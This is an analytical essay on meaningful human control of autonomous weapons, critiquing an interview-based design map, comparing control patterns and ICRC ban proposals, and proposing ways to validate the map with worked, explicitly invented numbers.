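Moving up the map shows why something is needed, and moving down shows how it is achieved. The drone has an antenna so that the crew can call off an attack, and the crew needs to do that in case civilians arrive after launch. An accountant who proposed to save money on the antenna could follow the links upwards to see what would be lost. An investigator could do the same with the drones in Ukraine that lacked antennas for remote control.

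The links between levels are rarely one to one. According to *Sports Organizations as Complex Systems*, which applies the method to an elite netball club, people generally achieve a purpose through several means from the level below, either as alternatives or in combination. For example, a drone without an antenna might still have a timer that disarms it after ten minutes. The timer limits how far the situation can change before the attack, but it can't react to a school bus that appears in the fifth minute. A hierarchy that includes both the antenna and the timer lets a team discuss whether one can replace the other.

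The design map, at least as the researchers describe it, has no level for physical parts, so an engineer can learn from it that radio silence affects autonomy but not which component would need to change. In a hierarchy, the lower levels are means to the higher ones, as pedals are a means of turning the wheels. But an operator's low need for awareness, in the map's bottom layer, is a consequence of the drone's autonomy, so reading the map from the bottom up gives causes rather than purposes. It would probably make sense for an engineer to keep the derived layer and add physical levels under each design requirement.

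*Supporting Decision-Making About Patient Mobility in the Intensive Care Unit* applies a newer version of the hierarchy to nurses' work. This version has another useful level, "values and priorities", directly below the purpose. It contains the criteria by which people judge how well the unit is achieving its purposes. A hospital might use the number of patients who can walk when they leave. For a weapon, a team would have to write down a criterion such as the longest acceptable time between the last human check of the target area and the strike.

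### Where the map departs from the interviews

The map is supposed to come from the interviews, and Van Diggelen and colleagues write that they sorted all the common constructs into the three types. But there are 17 common constructs and only 15 requirements, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. They may have merged some of the constructs; the obvious candidates are lethality with destructiveness, and autonomy with human involvement.

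Visibility makes the gap larger. The first dependency starts from it, but none of the 17 common constructs has that name or an obviously similar meaning. If it is one of the fifteen requirements and not a new label for an old construct, at most 14 of them can come from the list, so the researchers must have dropped or merged at least three common constructs. Visibility might be one of the 26 constructs that only one expert used, or the researchers might have added it from their own knowledge of military operations. Either would be reasonable, since a designer needs to know whether a mission is covert. But in either case, readers would be wrong to assume that at least two experts raised everything on the map, including the variable the paper uses to explain it.

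The lines have even less to do with the interviews. The experts named contrasts and rated cases, but nobody asked them which variables affect which others. Van Diggelen and colleagues support each of the two dependencies with a short engineering argument and don't calculate either from the ratings. The ratings could hardly have supported the dependencies anyway, because visibility was missing from the common constructs, which left nothing to correlate with autonomy, and a correlation would not have shown which variable affects the other.

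The map could have 54 lines between neighbouring layers (6 × 6 + 6 × 3), and the text gives reasons for two. An engineer who doubts any other line has no argument to examine. A missing line is even harder to interpret, because the researchers may have considered the dependency and rejected it, or never thought of it. It would help to justify each line in a sentence and mark whether one variable increases or decreases the other, though testing the lines is a separate task.

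The layers also leave out the disagreement that the interviews revealed. Both dependencies in the text link system autonomy to another variable, yet the experts' ratings of autonomy agreed barely better than random numbers would. Two engineers could both accept that "visibility influences autonomy" while one means that the drone steers itself and the other that it chooses its own targets. The dispute over autonomous weapons centres on the second meaning, while the first may raise few objections. A team using the map would do well to split autonomy by function (navigation, target selection, the decision to strike) before drawing any lines to it.

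### Variables without limits

Van Diggelen and colleagues set out to find "actionable requirements", and they call the fifteen items on the map requirements. But an item such as "abortability" is only a variable until somebody gives it a value that a tester can check. As the paper describes it, the map has no minimum for any variable and no combination that a designer must avoid.

The researchers present the map as an overview of the designer's options, and it would be unfair to expect twelve interviews to settle how late is too late for an abort. Many of the right values also depend on the mission. Two seconds might be plenty over an empty sea but far too little over a market. Still, the map doesn't stop a designer from choosing a bad option. The face-hunting drone, for example, sends no signals because its designers want it to stay hidden. It therefore has to find its victim by itself,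 so its operator needs little awareness of the scene after launch. This design is consistent with both dependencies the paper explains, yet the experts judged it the second most immoral of the eight.

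## Using the map to choose a form of control and limits of use

To set the map's variables, a team has to know how its weapon works, where people will use it and what could go wrong there. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) recommends analysing the technology, the context and the moral risks before choosing a design.

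### Three analyses before any choice

The technology matters because some machines are much easier to predict than others. The 2023 chapter uses NATO's three types of artificial intelligence. The first type follows rules that people wrote and usually does the same thing in the same situation, as a guided torpedo does. The second type learns from examples, so its makers control it partly by choosing the examples. The third type models its surroundings and the people in them and adapts to both, so it is the hardest to predict. An anti-radar munition that compares signals with a stored signature could belong to the first type, while a drone that recognises faces would normally belong to the second.

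To analyse the context, the team writes scenarios with people who know the work. These set out who decides what, when, with which information and under how much time pressure, and they include things going wrong. A case from Afghanistan in the chapter shows how much the details matter. Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and the American soldiers below can't tell whether families are inside. They can destroy the building, go in after the fighters or withdraw. Each option divides the danger differently between the soldiers and any civilians. Van Diggelen and colleagues think the legal principles of distinction (attack only military targets) and proportionality (don't cause excessive civilian harm) offer little guidance in such a case. A designer who gave a drone the rule "fire back at fighters on a roof" would be making the choice in advance for every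 such building.

The team then lists the values at stake and looks for the points in the scenarios where those values conflict. A robot that decides to search a house for terrorists sacrifices the residents' privacy for other people's safety, so a person should make that decision. The chapter recommends working through the scenarios, in virtual reality if necessary, with soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians so that they appreciate the conflicts.

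The underlying rule is that people make all the moral decisions and machines may only carry them out. A torpedo that hits the ship its crew aimed at carries out a decision, while an uncrewed boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat comes close to making one. A naval mine that waits for a particular ship's sound is in between, and van Diggelen and colleagues leave such cases to expert judgement. That leaves a lot open, since people could argue indefinitely about whether the Zaporizhzhia drone makes a moral decision or carries one out.

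A person also needs enough time and information to make a decision. When an automated car unexpectedly hands control back in a difficult situation, the driver has neither. The driver then becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a badly designed system as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

### Five control patterns

After these analyses, the team can choose a control pattern, a reusable arrangement of who controls a machine, what they control and when. In the paper on patterns that preceded the interview study, van Diggelen and colleagues describe five:

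| Pattern | What people do | Mental state they need | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Real-time | One person directs the machine and sees the result at once | Situation awareness | Small reconnaissance drone |
| 2. Distributed real-time | Several people share this work | Distributed situation awareness, in which the group has the whole picture between them | Reaper |
| 3. Prior | People give precise instructions before the machine acts | Anticipatory awareness | Harpy anti-radar munition |
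| 4. Goal-based | People set a goal, and the machine works out the actions | Anticipatory awareness and system understanding | Face-hunting drone |
| 5. Human-machine teaming | People and machines share a task and coordinate when necessary | Justified trust in the team | Soldiers and robot dogs searching a house |

Real-time control fails if the link breaks or the operator misunderstands the scene. Van Diggelen and colleagues include ethical and legal facts in situation awareness, so an operator who sees every tree and power line may still not be fully aware of the situation. The pilot of a reconnaissance drone, for instance, should notice that the drone is filming civilians in their homes.

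Operating a Reaper drone takes more attention than one person can give. Its pilot and sensor operator sit together, while a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst often work with them remotely. None of them needs to know everything, but they have to pass on what they know. If the analyst spots a child and the pilot hears about it only after firing, the group lacked control even though one member had the information.

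The paper illustrates prior control with a drone that photographs a village from low altitude on a fixed route around the village's sacred buildings. The planner made the moral decision when setting the route, so the drone has none to make. But the plan doesn't cover a funeral procession crossing the route. Van Diggelen and colleagues would call this an error of anticipatory awareness that could make the planner lose meaningful control.

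On this account, if two crews prepared equally well and only one encountered a funeral, that crew lost control and the other kept it, although neither could have known at launch which it would be. A designer can't write a requirement that depends on luck, so it would be more practical to ask whether the crew foresaw the situations a competent planner would have foreseen, and to treat what happened afterwards as evidence about that.

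Goal-based control adds the problem of predicting how the machine will pursue its goal. A driver who enters a destination in a navigation system doesn't choose the turns, but knows that there are roads to the place and that the system respects basic traffic rules. This is system understanding, and it doesn't require knowing the program's code. System understanding becomes harder as goals become vaguer, and van Diggelen and colleagues rule out orders such as "target all hostiles" or "win the battle" for goal-based control.

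In human-machine teaming, the machine would act more like a colleague. In the paper's example, two robots scout ahead through a building. One detects a hidden compartment, the other detects the body heat of an insurgent in a closet, and the soldiers investigate and make the arrest. The soldiers have less to do than if they steered the robots, but they have to stay ready to step in. The pattern fails if the soldiers trust the robots more than the robots' record justifies. Van Diggelen and colleagues considered teaming unfeasible when they wrote the paper, partly because language models were not good enough teammates. Better models would remove only part of the difficulty, because justified trust also takes time and shared experience.

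### Twenty-seven combinations and a reason to go higher

The five patterns come from three choices with three options each, which give 27 combinations. People can control a machine's actions, its goals, or the joint activity of people and machine. They can do so in real time, beforehand, or on and off during the task, as a team does. The controller can be one person, several people, or people and machines together.

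Many of the map's 27 options are already used in everyday technology. In a car with lane assistance, the driver and the machine control the steering together in real time. On some ships, one person sets waypoints during the voyage and leaves the steering to the autopilot, which is goal-based control in real time. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe all 27 options as viable and say they picked their five because these cover the main military systems under debate. Calling all of them viable seems generous, since controlling a joint activity only beforehand, for example, would conflict with their own view that people in a team can't fully disengage. The options also group together very different cases, since prior control may happen minutes or years ahead.

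A higher number means more complexity, not a morally better or worse system. Amoroso and Tamburrini's five levels, by contrast, run from most to least human control over targets. Van Diggelen and colleagues nevertheless want a "compelling reason" for using a higher-numbered pattern, because it needs more sophisticated technology. Goal-based control needs a machine that can explain itself well enough for people to understand it, and teaming needs one that can also model its teammates and coordinate with them. Higher-numbered patterns are also harder to test. They make it harder to assign responsibility too, because more people and machines share control and because someone who set only a goal can more easily claim to have meant something else.

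Four features of a task can justify a higher pattern: events move too fast for people, the machine must not transmit, the link is unreliable, or there are too many machines to steer. High risk and unpredictable surroundings favour a lower one. But a mission can have features of both kinds. A drone that has to hide over a crowded city can't transmit, which rules out live video, and nobody can predict what will happen in the city over two hours, which rules out prior control. The rule doesn't say which features take priority in such cases. This drone probably shouldn't fly this mission, but a commander under pressure may well read "compelling reason" as permission to use a higher pattern.

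### A radar hunter that has to hide for two hours

The following example uses invented numbers. A commander wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar in open country before aircraft pass. The enemy switches the radar on only now and then, so a loitering munition may have to circle for up to two hours. If the enemy detects the munition, they will keep the radar off.

**From concealment to autonomy.** Concealment is a functional requirement that here rules out any transmission from the munition, including video. Software therefore has to recognise the radar and start the attack.

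**From autonomy to prior control.** The team rules out both real-time patterns because they need live information, and teaming because the munition couldn't consult anyone. That leaves prior and goal-based control, and the team picks prior control because it is the lower of the two. The instruction must therefore be precise. "Attack a radar with this signature, inside this boundary, before 14:00" would be precise enough, while "attack any hostile radar" would leave the munition much more freedom.

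**From prior control to anticipatory awareness.** The crew now has to imagine what could make the attack wrong within two hours. The enemy might drive the radar to a school, a bus full of displaced families might stop beside it, or the two sides might agree a ceasefire. In AFP's *Robots tueurs* (2026), Laurent Gisel, who heads the arms unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), also raises the possibility that the radar stands on infrastructure that civilians use. A munition that senses only the radar's signal would detect none of this.

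**From anticipatory awareness to limits.** The crew can't foresee everything, but it can reduce what there is to foresee. Let *r* be the average number of unforeseen changes per square kilometre per hour that would make an attack wrong, *A* the search area and *T* the time since somebody last checked that area. If the changes occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is

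P = 1 − e^(−rAT)

In open country, suppose that r = 0.001. An area of 50 km² and a time of two hours give rAT = 0.1, and so P ≈ 9.5%. If the commander accepts at most 5%, rAT has to stay below about 0.051. The search area must then shrink as the time grows:

| Time since the last check | Largest area, open country (r = 0.001) | Largest area, town (r = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 51 km² | 0.51 km² |
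| 2 hours | 26 km² | 0.26 km² |
| 3 hours | 17 km² | 0.17 km² |
| 9 hours | 5.7 km² | 0.06 km² |

Time is counted from the crew's last check, not from launch. If their latest photographs are an hour old when the munition takes off, a two-hour flight belongs in the three-hour row. In a town, the permitted area is so small that the munition has hardly anywhere to search. This is consistent with van Diggelen and colleagues' statement that the real Harpy is not meant for highly unpredictable places such as cities.

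They also write that the Harpy's makers limited its search to two hours to help the user anticipate events. Fuel was presumably also a factor. If the user's foresight is what matters, the nine hours of the later Harpy NG are a change for the worse.

The numbers are not very reliable. Armies don't have good values for *r*, and the formula assumes that changes happen at a steady random rate, which isn't true of an enemy who deliberately parks a radar beside a school. The formula also counts changes anywhere in the area, although most of them will be far from the radar, so it overstates the risk of any one strike. The 5% is a moral choice that somebody has to defend. But the calculation turns "limit time and area" into requirements that a tester can check, namely that the munition must accept only one signature and must disarm itself outside the 26 km² area or two hours after the last check.

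### Adding a way to call it off

If the team adds a radio receiver and an abort command, the munition stays as hidden as before, but the crew again needs situation awareness. They have to get it from a scout, another drone or a headquarters that hears of the ceasefire.

If the crew learned of half the relevant changes and aborted in time, the rate of changes that do not lead to an abort would halve, and the permitted area would double to about 51 km² for two hours. A commander who used the whole permitted area would bring the risk back to 5% and put a larger area in danger. The receiver achieves very little if no one is watching the area.

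The team also has to decide what the munition does if it loses the signal. An enemy could use a jammer to block the abort command if the munition is set to continue the attack, or to protect the radar if it is set to abort. Aborting is safer for civilians, so the choice shows how much military effect the team will sacrifice for control.

A two-way link changes more, because the munition could keep silent while searching and send a picture once it has found the radar, when concealment matters less. The crew could then see the bus and abort. Such links are not unusual. Human Rights Watch's *International Committee of the Red Cross Backs Killer Robot Ban* (2021) describes loitering munitions as set up to let an operator monitor and intervene, unlike the fire-and-forget Harpy in the patterns paper. The weak point is the operator, who may wait two hours for a picture and then have ten seconds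 to judge it. If the operator fails to notice the bus, investigators will probably start with the operator, and the link will have created a moral crumple zone.

The 2023 chapter describes such divisions of labour as team design patterns, reusable solutions to recurring problems in human-machine teams. It has ten of them. They separate moral tasks from others, whereas the five control patterns start from what people must know:

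- In TDP1, a machine does a task with no moral side. In TDP2, a person does a moral task.
- In TDP3, they do a moral task together, for example when software estimates civilian damage for a commander.
- In TDP4, a person watches whether the machine is getting into morally sensitive work. TDP5 adds that the person then takes over.
- In TDP6, a person settles the moral part beforehand. In TDP7, several people do so. TDP8 combines prior control with a human decision at the last moment.
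- In TDP9, the machine makes moral decisions itself with a computer model of morality. In TDP10, it only recognises that a situation is morally sensitive and calls a person.

The silent munition follows TDP6, or TDP7 if the staff set its limits together. A munition with the two-way link follows TDP8. TDP10 would need a camera and software that detect people near the radar and alert the crew, and it would work only if the software rarely missed anyone.

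Van Diggelen and colleagues generally favour combining control before the mission with control during it. People have time to think beforehand but must guess at the circumstances, and by the time they may know them, during the mission, they have no time to think. Van Diggelen and colleagues would therefore have people make as many moral decisions as possible before the mission and keep real-time control for last-minute corrections. For the radar hunter, that means studying the area and limiting the search in advance, even if the weapon has a link on board.

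### The face-hunting drone

The face-hunting drone from *Slaughterbots*, like the silent radar hunter, is out of contact after launch, but van Diggelen and colleagues place it under goal-based control and judge it insufficiently controllable. Its user would have to know whether it attacks a target standing among bystanders, how it tells similar people apart and what it does when a face is half hidden. They think it unlikely that any user could know this.

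They also consider and reject the idea that the user could simply trust the manufacturer and the agency that certified the drone. They argue that both were too far from the event to know its circumstances, and that the user didn't make the moral decision either. This objection is reasonable, but it also applies to the Harpy, since nobody knows the exact circumstances when it dives at a radar.

How much the user can predict distinguishes the two weapons better than the label "goal-based" does. "Find a radar with this signature and destroy it" is also a goal, and van Diggelen and colleagues accept that actions and goals lie on a continuum. The effects of attacking a radar are easier to predict because its signal is fairly distinctive, which helps software match it, and a radar in open country often has few people around it. They are harder to predict when the target is a person identified by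 face, because a face looks different as the light and angle change, and the person moves among other people.

If prediction is what counts, how soldiers use the drone matters as much as its design. For example, soldiers might watch a walled compound for a week, learn that one man lives there alone, and release the drone over the wall for three minutes. They might then be able to answer all the questions about bystanders and lookalikes. The paper doesn't discuss such a case, and its argument doesn't obviously rule it out.

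### The moral operational design domain

Conditions like these make up a system's moral operational design domain, within which its behaviour is morally acceptable. Van Diggelen and colleagues illustrate it with Goalkeeper, an anti-missile system for warships made by Thales. Navies let it fire by itself only against fast incoming missiles in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris is less likely to hurt anyone. A harbour full of ferries would be outside its domain.

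Gisel takes much the same view of naval missile defences in general. He told AFP that crews supervise them without approving each shot and that the risk to civilians on the high seas is limited. Gisel wants a treaty with prohibitions and the designers are wary of one, so their agreement is useful to a team looking for a model.

For the radar hunter, the team could write the domain as a list: open country, one radar signature, at most 26 km², at most two hours since the last check, and no civilians near the places where the radar could be. The munition can check its position and the time, but the crew has to check for civilians. A team should mark beside each condition who or what will notice when it no longer holds, because a condition that nobody monitors offers little protection.

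Each added condition makes the domain smaller, and the domain may end up empty. No context and no way of using the system would then be acceptable, which van Diggelen and colleagues equate with a ban. They think the domain is empty for systems that can do great harm and are too unpredictable for people to control. Proving that a domain is empty is hard, however, because a designer can always propose a narrower context, such as the walled compound. The domain can also be so narrow that no commander could be certain of operating inside it, and a cautious ministry might treat such a domain as empty.

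### Whether a decision made hours earlier is enough

Some critics reject prior control, however carefully the crew prepares, because they think control has to cover each individual attack. *Autonomous weapons* (2021), an ICRC statement to the Geneva talks, supplies the main premise, that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the specific target or the precise time or place of the strike. In *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, a speech he gave as the ICRC's president, Maurer asked how such a user can protect civilians. He imagined a weapon whose sensor mistakes civilian buses for troop transports and which then strikes buses over a wide area, with no way to switch it off.

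On this view, the radar hunter's crew made a decision at noon about a type of object in an area. Nobody decided at 13:50 to attack this particular radar with a bus beside it, and legal judgements about civilians depend on facts such as the bus's presence.

A defender of prior control can reply that every weapon involves some delay. A cruise missile may fly for an hour towards a building, and civilians may enter it in the meantime. If delay alone destroyed control, long-range missiles without an abort command would lack it too. But the missile's crew knows which building the missile will hit and can study that building. The radar hunter's crew has more to anticipate because it doesn't know exactly what the weapon will hit or where. Narrowing the search area reduces this difference, and very little of it remains if the area is small enough and the radar can't move.

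The critics also need to specify what counts as one attack. A munition that can explode only once makes one attack per launch, and a person decides to launch it. With a swarm, or a gun that keeps firing, a single activation may produce dozens of strikes. Requiring approval for each strike would rule out the autonomous mode of a ship's missile defences, which even the ICRC's expert regards as a limited risk. Requiring only that a person be able to stop each strike would allow supervised ship defences and the radar hunter with a two-way link, but not the one without.

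Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argues for deciding in advance because people can't reason carefully at the speed of a missile attack or stay alert through the weeks an underwater vehicle takes to cross the ocean. Devitt's model is the advance care directive, in which people state what medical treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Commanders would similarly write an "advance control directive" after working with the system in training, trials and simulations. A simulation could slow down fast events and speed up slow ones so that people could think each decision through.

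The comparison helps with the timing of decisions but less with their moral basis. A patient who signs a directive decides about her own body, while a commander decides about other people, who haven't agreed to anything. The patient also usually has a doctor at the bedside who can see that the situation differs from the one she imagined, and the silent munition has no equivalent. Devitt presents the directive as a method and doesn't set the legal or operational limits each directive would need.

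The case for prior control of the radar hunter seems decent in unpopulated areas with tight limits on its use, but it weakens quickly as people come nearer.

### The case for banning weapons that hunt people

The ICRC wants to ban some autonomous weapons, but not all automation in weapons. In Al-Monitor (2026), Gisel names two categories it wants banned: weapons whose effects the operators can't adequately predict, and weapons that target people directly. The ICRC's August 2026 working paper supports the second ban with arguments from two bodies of law.

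The first is the law of armed conflict, which protects fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering. Someone may be a lawful target when the crew activates the weapon but lying injured by the time it fires. The weapon would have to detect this change, but a raised hand or a dropped rifle means different things in different situations. The paper also mentions possible violations of the ban on "no quarter", which means fighting so as to leave no survivors.

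The second is human rights law, under which police may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The ICRC expects that anti-personnel autonomous weapons, once developed, could be used in law enforcement. A machine that attacks anyone who fits a profile would probably break those rules.

In the AFP interview, Gisel also objects on ethical grounds that such weapons reduce human beings to data and let a machine process decide who lives and who dies. This objection would apply even if the weapon were perfectly accurate. If the man in the walled compound were the man in the photograph, alone, armed and unwilling to surrender, Gisel would still object, while a designer who judges control by prediction would not.

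Anti-personnel mines offer a precedent for a ban. Gisel calls them an old form of autonomous weapon, which states banned because whoever lays a mine can't know whether a soldier or a civilian will step on it. In a campaign paper, ICRC (2026) points to the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed before armies used them widely. There may still be time to do the same for autonomous weapons. According to The Straits Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, nobody was known to have used fully autonomous weapons against human targets by August 2026. A UN report quoted by Human Rights Watch in 2021 described fighters in Libya being "hunted down and remotely engaged" by a Turkish loitering munition, but the phrase doesn't show whether software chose the targets.

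### What the designers answer

Van Diggelen and colleagues object to a general ban on weapons that lack meaningful human control. Inspectors couldn't tell whether people control a weapon by testing the weapon alone, as they can test a shell for a banned chemical, because control depends on the people, the technology and the context together. States would interpret the ban differently, and those that took it seriously could weaken their own forces. A ban would also give up the technology's benefits, which could be immoral. They ask whether it is right to put soldiers in the line of fire because a robot that could have replaced them didn't meet the requirement in every possible situation. They would instead restrict autonomy by context, for example by allowing armed land robots on open battlefields and forbidding them in cities.

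Some governments argue similarly. Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, told parliament that autonomous weapons could reduce risks to personnel and that Britain would use them with "context-appropriate human involvement", as UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports. The United States has claimed that autonomous functions can reduce harm to civilians, according to OhmyNews' *AI 살상무기, 투명하게 고약한 러시아와 매끄러운 궤변 미국* (2026), which calls the American case sophistry. Whether the claim is true depends on the weapon and on what the force would otherwise have used, so it can't settle the matter for all weapons.

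This reply works better against a blanket ban than against the ICRC's proposal, which would leave Goalkeeper and most radar hunters legal, within limits. A force could also still send a remotely controlled robot in place of a soldier. An anti-personnel ban would mainly restrict missions where a force wants to attack people without a working link to an operator. Such missions may not be rare under heavy jamming, but nobody can see a fighter surrender during them.

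The two sides disagree more about machine learning. Van Diggelen and colleagues think users can understand a system well enough from its behaviour. The heads of the UN and the ICRC, in their 2023 appeal, called machine-learning algorithms "fundamentally unpredictable software" and wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons controlled by them (NE Herald, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*). This ban would rule out most modern image recognition, even for a weapon that attacks only tanks. The designers seem to have the better argument, at least for a system that has stopped learning and that its makers have tested in the conditions of use.

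The expert report of September 2026 contains no ban on targeting people, as OhmyNews notes. The campaign for one continues, for instance in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog. Such a ban would probably not have covered the drone at Zaporizhzhia, because its software apparently looked for propane tanks, not people. Another ICRC proposal, in its August working paper (ICRC, 2026), would have covered the drone by limiting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", meaning objects such as tanks and military radars that are military in themselves. A propane tank at a petrol station is not such an object, regardless of who refuels there.

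## Checking whether the map itself is sound

The radar hunter's limits followed from the map's variables and the dependencies between them, so a mistake in the map could end up in the weapon. A careful team would check whether the variables are the right ones, whether the dependencies hold, and whether engineers design better with the map than without it. Each point needs its own check, because the map could list the right variables but connect them wrongly, or be correct in every detail without changing how engineers design.

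Van Diggelen and colleagues checked only the variables, refining the grouping until they agreed among themselves. They acknowledge that their small panel limits how far the findings generalise, and that the experts they picked may hold unusual views for their fields. They recommend surveys, in-depth interviews, comparative case studies and other analyses, including automated text analysis with language models. A survey could show whether many people understand a label in the same way, and case studies could test the dependencies, but none of these methods would show whether the map helps anyone design a weapon.

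Nobody seems to have published a replication of the interviews, an extension of the map or an account of a team using it. Two likely sources of such work are ELSA Lab Defence, a Dutch project on the ethical, legal and societal aspects of military AI that partly funded the study, and HFM-330, a NATO research group whose work influenced the choice of cases. NATO released a report on human control in January 2026. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, it presents 17 approaches, ranging from technical design to organisational training. The map also has 17 common constructs, but this is probably a coincidence, because the approaches are things to do and the constructs are differences between systems. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, published a different map of practices that strengthen human agency, as a step towards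 a toolkit, but neither this nor the NATO report tests the 2025 interview study's map.

### Comparing the list with other lists

The easiest check is to see whether the 17 common constructs include the variables described as important in other sources. A team can do this without new interviews.

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists five elements. Weaponeering closely matches destructiveness in the map, awareness loosely matches situation awareness and training, and context control only partly matches the predictability of the environment. Prediction and accountability have no match. Human judgment is also missing from the map, although Heijnen (2024) reports that preserving it was the only point of international agreement a Dutch government advisory body could find. These three omissions are defensible because a designer can't set prediction, accountability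 or human judgment directly.

Two other gaps are harder to defend. No common construct covers the size of the radar hunter's search area or the time since somebody last checked that area, and these were its most important limits. Van Diggelen and colleagues do mention time and space among the legally relevant features of such weapons. The eight cases may explain the omission, since only the anti-radar drone's description gave a search time, and none gave a search area. Either variable could be among the 26 constructs that a single expert used, but those didn't enter the shared vocabulary.

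### Sorting the constructs again

The next check is whether other people would form the same groups. Two coders who took no part in the interviews could independently sort the 156 constructs. They would need each label, its poles and what the expert said about it, because a label like "situation awareness" is ambiguous. They shouldn't see the ratings, so that the ratings can serve as an independent test of the groups.

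If the coders form their own groups, an analyst can check whether they agree on which pairs of constructs belong together. The 156 constructs make 156 × 155 / 2 = 12,090 pairs, and only 451, or 3.7%, belong to the same common construct in the published grouping. A coder who left every construct on its own would therefore agree with the researchers on 96.3% of the pairs, so the raw percentage is useless and the analyst has to correct it for chance.

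The correction is easier to follow if both coders use a fixed set of groups. In this invented example, they each assign 60 constructs to three of the published groups:

| | Coder B: timing of control | Coder B: human involvement | Coder B: autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: timing of control | 14 | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| Coder A: human involvement | 3 | 10 | 7 | 20 |
| Coder A: autonomy | 1 | 4 | 15 | 20 |
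| Total | 18 | 18 | 24 | 60 |

The coders agree on 14 + 10 + 15 = 39 constructs, or 65%. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this purpose, compares that share with the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, 0.65. The expected share, pₑ, assumes that each coder assigns labels at random but uses each label as often as in the table. Both would then choose "timing of control" with probability 20/60 × 18/60 = 0.10. The other two groups add 0.10 and 0.13, so pₑ is about 0.33 and κ is about 0.48. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. No pass mark is universal, but 0.48 would be a weak basis for a shared vocabulary.

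The table also shows that the coders disagree on 21 constructs. In 11 of these, one coder chose human involvement and the other chose autonomy. Merging the two groups would raise kappa to about 0.62, but this might discard a distinction that designers need, since a weapon can do a great deal by itself while a person approves every strike. A better remedy is to write clearer definitions and have two new coders repeat the coding.

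A language model could serve as another coder. It would be fast, so the analyst could run it many times to see how stable its groups are. The analyst should compare its groups with those of human coders in the same way, because a model might group two constructs that share a phrase even if the experts meant different things by it. To use the model on interview transcripts, the researchers would have to run it on their own computers or get the participants' permission.

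### Data that outsiders can't see

Nobody outside the project can currently do this sorting, because the full data aren't public. The researchers had promised participants that nobody could trace their responses to them. Deleting the names would not be enough, because the panel included only one person from the military and all twelve were leading figures in a small field in Australia or the Netherlands. A grid also records what its author considers immoral, and some of the cases resemble existing weapons. A serving officer might reasonably not want superiors to read those judgments.

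The researchers could share some of the data without revealing who took part. They could remove identifying phrases from the 156 labels and their poles, then publish them in random order without linking any to a person or profession. Outside coders could then try grouping the labels, though they wouldn't have the explanations that make some of them clear. An independent analyst could sign a confidentiality agreement, check the full grids for problems such as reversed poles, and publish only the results. For a future study, the consent form could ask each participant which parts of their data the researchers may share.

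### Whether more interviews would add variables

Researchers often stop interviewing at "saturation", when new interviews no longer produce new ideas. The paper reports no such check, but its counts allow a rough one. If the twelve interviews were in random order, each of the 26 constructs that only one expert used would have had a 1 in 12 chance of coming from the last interview. The twelfth interview would therefore have added 26 / 12 ≈ 2.2 new constructs on average, and a thirteenth would probably have added nearly as many, so the interviews had not reached saturation.

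This matters less if the additions are like "airborne versus land-based", which has little to do with control. A sensible stopping rule would count only new constructs that a designer could use. The interviewers could stop after, say, four interviews in a row that added none, provided the interviewees were not all from the same profession.

The rule that at least two experts must mention a construct makes a small panel more likely to miss concerns. Suppose a concern would occur to one expert in ten. With 12 experts, there is a 28% chance that nobody mentions it and a 38% chance that exactly one does, so it fails to become a common construct about two times in three. With 30 experts, that chance falls to 18%. If the concern occurs only to lawyers, a panel of any size without lawyers will miss it.

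A second panel of 30 might therefore include five people from each of six groups: weapon operators, commanders, military lawyers, engineers, human-factors specialists and philosophers. Having five from each would show whether one person's view is typical of their profession. The panel should also include people from outside Australia and the Netherlands, preferably from countries that have recently operated or faced such weapons. SIPRI's document describes a similar ambition to have people from different professions and parts of the world create its toolkit together.

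Half of the second panel could discuss the original eight cases while the other half discussed a new set that included a supervised missile defence system and a drone whose crew chooses the site but not the object. If the whole panel received new cases and produced a different list, nobody could tell whether the people or the cases had caused the difference. Some difference between the halves would be normal. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, an overview of research for the British defence ministry, notes that the nature of human involvement and the reason for it vary with the use and the type of system. The constructs that recur in both halves would be the strongest candidates for a general map.

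The wording of the question may also matter. The interviewers asked about "control", a word that Devitt would replace with "command". On Devitt's view, control means that an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene, and it seems paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then limit them to meet this requirement. An expert who understands "control" this way may think mainly of radio links and abort buttons, whereas "command" might suggest orders, delegation and who answers to whom. The interviewers could test this by using each word with a randomly chosen half of the panel. In the first study, only 9 of the 111 grouped mentions concerned the organisation. If "command" produced many more, the wording would partly explain why there were so few.

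A small team can manage only about thirty interviews of two hours each, so larger numbers require a survey. Several hundred people could rate a few described systems on constructs from the existing list, which would test whether they understand "autonomy" or "trust" any more consistently than the twelve experts did. A survey based on a list can't reveal much that the list omits, but one open question at the end would help.

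### Turning the lines into predictions

The map's lines need different evidence, because even perfect agreement on the variables wouldn't show that one affects another. The first step is to state each line in a form that some possible observation would contradict. "Visibility influences system autonomy" is too vague for that. A sharper version would be that a weapon that must not transmit leaves the choice of target to software. Some systems already discussed can be compared with this statement:

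| System | Transmits during use? | Who or what picks the target? | Fits the statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper | Yes | People | Yes |
| Silent anti-radar munition | No | Software | Yes |
| Silent missile sent to fixed coordinates | No | People | No |
| Drone steered through an optical fibre | No radio | People | No |
| Goalkeeper firing by itself | Yes, with its radar | Software | Does not contradict it, but needs another explanation |

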